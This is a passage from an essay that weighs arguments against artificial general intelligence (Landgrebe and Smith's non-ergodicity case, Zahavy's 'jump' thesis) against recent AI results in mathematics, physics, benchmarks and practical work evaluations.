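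A language model is more like Turing's child than Babbage's engine, since nobody writes the rules it uses to answer. But an updated version of Lovelace's objection would be that a model can do only what its training data have prepared it for, while new situations keep arising that are unlike the data.

### The argument from non-ergodic systems

Landgrebe and Smith gave this objection a mathematical form in October 2026, when they defended their book against its critics. Their argument goes roughly like this:

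1. Human intelligence and the world it deals with are complex systems, and complex systems are non-ergodic.
2. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system, whether by writing equations or by training a network.
3. In particular, a trained model is guaranteed to work only if later situations come from the same probability distribution as its training data, and in a non-ergodic world they don't.
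4. Computers can only run mathematical models, so no computer will ever have general intelligence.

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over all players, the growth factor per round is

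½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the group's average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which makes the typical growth factor per round

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

and the typical player loses about 5% a round. For players who start with $100, the two figures soon separate:

| Rounds | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player with equal wins and losses |
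|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 |
| 20 | $265 | $35 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few very lucky players hold most of the money. A player who knew only the average would badly misjudge their own likely result.

The gamble is non-ergodic, but its odds aren't hard to learn from past rounds. A player who knows them can choose to stake a quarter of their money each time. A win then multiplies their wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, for a typical growth factor of about 1.006 per round, so they slowly get richer.

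Or suppose someone draws one of two bent coins from a bag and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average over both coins is 50%, but the share of heads in any single run approaches either 90% or 10%, so this process is non-ergodic too. A learner who has seen many such runs can still tell which coin it is after a few tosses and predict the rest well.

Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is only an illustration and that real complex systems lack its regularity. They are right, because in real life the odds change and outcomes occur that nobody had listed. But this means that most of the argument depends on the distribution changing, and ergodicity matters less than they suggest.

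Training minimizes the average loss on past examples. It is a standard result that this average is a good estimate of future loss only if future examples come from the same distribution. When they don't, good results in training provide "no guarantee as to future performance", as Landgrebe and Smith put it. But they need to show that the model *will* fail, which is a much stronger claim. For example, many people who learned to drive in Madrid manage to drive in snow in Oslo, even though their training didn't guarantee it.

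Weather is a good test case because it is turbulent and never repeats exactly. In 2023 Google DeepMind compared GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of weather records, with the leading conventional forecasting system. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures when forecasting weather from after its training period. Its forecasts get worse with each day ahead, and no method can predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but people don't need to know that to act intelligently.

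### Universal approximation and the simulated brain

Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical replies. One appeals to the universal approximation theorems, according to which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. If intelligent behavior is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorems don't show that training will find the right weights, that real situations don't stay within a fixed range, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. They are right that the theorems can't settle the matter, and they grant that what a network can represent "is not the bottleneck".

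The other reply appeals to physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. If a brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith object that this principle is a conjecture, and that applying it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and wouldn't predict an open environment.

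The number of particles is a good reason not to try building AGI by copying a brain atom by atom, but language models aren't made that way. The last point would also rule out general intelligence in people, because a person's life is also a single course of events and nobody's brain contains a model that predicts an open environment. A simulated person who handled new situations as well as the original would be generally intelligent without such a model.

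In answering the physicists, Landgrebe and Smith also make a concession. They are materialists, and they say they don't claim that a complex system's behavior is "uncomputable once known", only that nobody can obtain a model of it. They later describe this impossibility as practical and compatible with simulation in principle. They still conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but their claim is now about what people can find out rather than what computers can do.

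### Whether people would fail too

Rapaport made a similar point about their book in 2023, saying that it showed at most a practical impossibility with present mathematics. He also noticed that a textbook they rely on describes complex systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the view that nobody will ever understand them.

His other main reply is that a machine doesn't have to emulate a brain perfectly, because models are useful when they leave things out. Someone flying a hot-air balloon doesn't need to track the atoms in it, and the extra detail would only get in the way. Landgrebe and Smith use a bottle of water as an example of a system that becomes non-ergodic when someone heats or shakes it. An engineer who wrote to Rapaport used a glass of water to make the opposite point. The motion of its molecules is hopelessly complicated, but engineers work out how much accuracy the job requires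 and design for that.

Conversation turned out to require less accuracy than Landgrebe and Smith expected. In a book published a few months before ChatGPT's release, they wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately to any given conversation. Chatbots still respond badly at times, as people do, but they now handle ordinary conversation well, whether or not Rapaport is right that they don't understand what they write.

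The argument also has trouble meeting one of the five requirements from the third section, that it not rule out general intelligence in people. Everything that prepares a person for new situations comes from the past, through evolution or experience, so if learning from the past can't prepare a system for a changing world, it can't prepare people either.

By Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of intelligence, people can cope with such a world, so they need to name something that lets the brain do this and that no trained system could have. They suggest practical intelligence, which works unconsciously and for which they say no training data could ever exist. This may be a real gap, but robots have already learned some physical skills from video and human demonstrations, so training data does exist for at least part of practical intelligence.

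### Einstein in the elevator

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a narrower claim about one kind of novelty. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy argues that a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity.

Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it rained, then the street is wet. Induction finds the rule from many cases of rain and wet streets. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising, as when someone sees a wet street under a clear sky and thinks of a burst pipe. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces new axioms. He calls this kind of abduction the jump, after a diagram that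 Einstein drew in a letter in 1952.

Einstein had almost no data pointing to a new theory of gravity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to correct.

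Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy argues that this required imagining physical sensations, and that a model trained on text can't do so. He hopes that world models in which a system can act, for example by cutting an elevator's cable, will provide what such a model lacks.

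Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions and find the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. He also says a model might notice that Newton's theory, in which gravity acts at a distance, fits badly with the field theories of electromagnetism. That mismatch was a reason to revise Newton's theory even without new data, but Zahavy denies that a language model could choose the right new principle.

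He argues that this takes imagined sensation because Einstein did it that way. One case can't show that it is the only way, just as the habits of good chess players didn't show that a computer had to play like them. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) gives Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900, without needing to imagine any sensation, Planck explained the light that hot objects give off by proposing that energy comes in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant.

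Balani and Panda argue instead that a transformer with fixed weights, whatever its size, lacks a physical mechanism that gives errors consequences serious enough to force it to revise its beliefs. But an agent revises a proof when a checker rejects it, though the rejection has almost no other consequence for the agent. They would therefore also have to show that finding new principles requires errors to have serious consequences.

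Other replies are more direct. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) offers a documented episode as a possible counterexample to the view that every scientific abduction needs a body, though it denies that current models have general scientific creativity. According to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), Zahavy's limit is still disputed because systems such as Google's Co-Scientist have proposed hypotheses that laboratory experiments later confirmed. Such successes don't refute Zahavy, though, because a hypothesis about a particular drug or gene can be new and correct without being a new set of axioms.

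The hardest part of testing Zahavy's claim is deciding what counts as a jump. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) defines part of this precisely. A model gets an incomplete mathematical structure that has an obvious completion, plus conditions that rule that completion out. In the simplest example, a hidden set lies between two sets with one element each, and the obvious guess is that it also has one element. But the hidden set can have up to three elements, and it must have an operation that leaves the incoming element in place, moves something else, and undoes itself when repeated. The only solution is a set of three elements in which the incoming element stays put and the other two trade places.

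Shi and colleagues tested 14 models on 259 such problems. The models gave the ruled-out completion once in 13,300 answers, and three of the models solved 159 of 162 trials in the main test. So language models can abandon an obvious answer and construct an unfamiliar one. But the researchers supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, and they acknowledge that Einstein had to find both himself.

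A better test would be to train a model only on text written before 1907 and see whether it proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. This would be hard to do, because far less text survives from that period and developers would have to exclude every later document. If the model failed, the reason might only be that it had too little training data.

### Open problems in mathematics and physics

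Zahavy proposes his remedy for the physical sciences, but he says mathematics requires the jump too. Models have since been tried on many mathematical problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an internal model had found on ten long-standing problems, using about $2,000 worth of computation.

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these open problems.

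The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to produce 17 million lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

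In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody yet knows how far he was right. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version used many familiar ideas that people had perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to combine. At first glance, he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was new theory. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version is 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge has not released it.

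Claude's contribution is also hard to separate from Alpöge's. In the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that had worked in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right analogous case. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and suggested a crucial detail about how long a certain chain of constructions had to be. If the jump was the idea of combining the methods, much of it was Alpöge's. OpenAI's less famous October results are better evidence of what a model can do without such guidance.

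*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Several answers that the researchers first marked wrong were right, and the errors were in the human solutions. The problems were well defined and had known starting assumptions, which is the kind of work Zahavy already expected models to do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in the field.

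These results refute the updated version of Lovelace's objection if it means that a model can't produce anything its data don't contain. They count less directly against Landgrebe and Smith, who could say that mathematics isn't a complex system in their sense, because its rules are explicit and a valid proof stays valid when circumstances change. But Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with fresh material will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was such a sequence, and so is almost any message of a few dozen words that someone types into a chatbot.

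### Leaked answers and broken tests

Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case when they argue that benchmark scores overstate what models can do. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of the SWE-bench software test, on which top models had scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. The company's staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

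Remembered solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct programs lower it. The 59.4% applies only to the benchmark problems that the model had repeatedly failed, where flawed tests are most likely to turn up.

Leading models scored only about 23% on a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the new problems were also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the gap. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3%, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* (2026). Part of this benchmark is public too, so leakage may have helped again, but it is unlikely to account for most of the 57-point rise.

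Other tests have similar faults. When researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could fill it in, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects whether test questions have leaked into training data. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result.

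This is a good reason to distrust a single high score. Landgrebe and Smith add that it doesn't support their impossibility claim, because a flawed test can't show that an ability is missing. Leaks also can't explain the results on open problems, since nobody had the answers.

### Work without an answer key

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Its report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, says that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

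GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* says Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

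A model could help settle a 167-year-old conjecture but not write an acceptable research report, partly because failed attempts do little harm when a computer can identify the successful ones. If a model solves one open problem in eleven and a proof checker picks out the valid proofs, the other ten attempts waste only some computing time. Finding one good report among eleven requires someone to read them all and be able to tell which is good. The models in Epoch's study were poor judges, favoring their own work over better work.

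Training has the same difficulty, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score each attempt. Success in mathematics therefore shows that a model can go well beyond its data when its attempts can be checked reliably. It is weak evidence about fields where they can't be, and general intelligence includes both kinds of field. The failures are limited evidence too, because six models fell short of one organization's standard in one month, and a person who can't prove theorems or write a good report still has general intelligence.

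Ethan Mollick calls the result "Jagged AGI" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and worked out prices and a marketing plan. But it had no way to find out that day whether anyone would subscribe.
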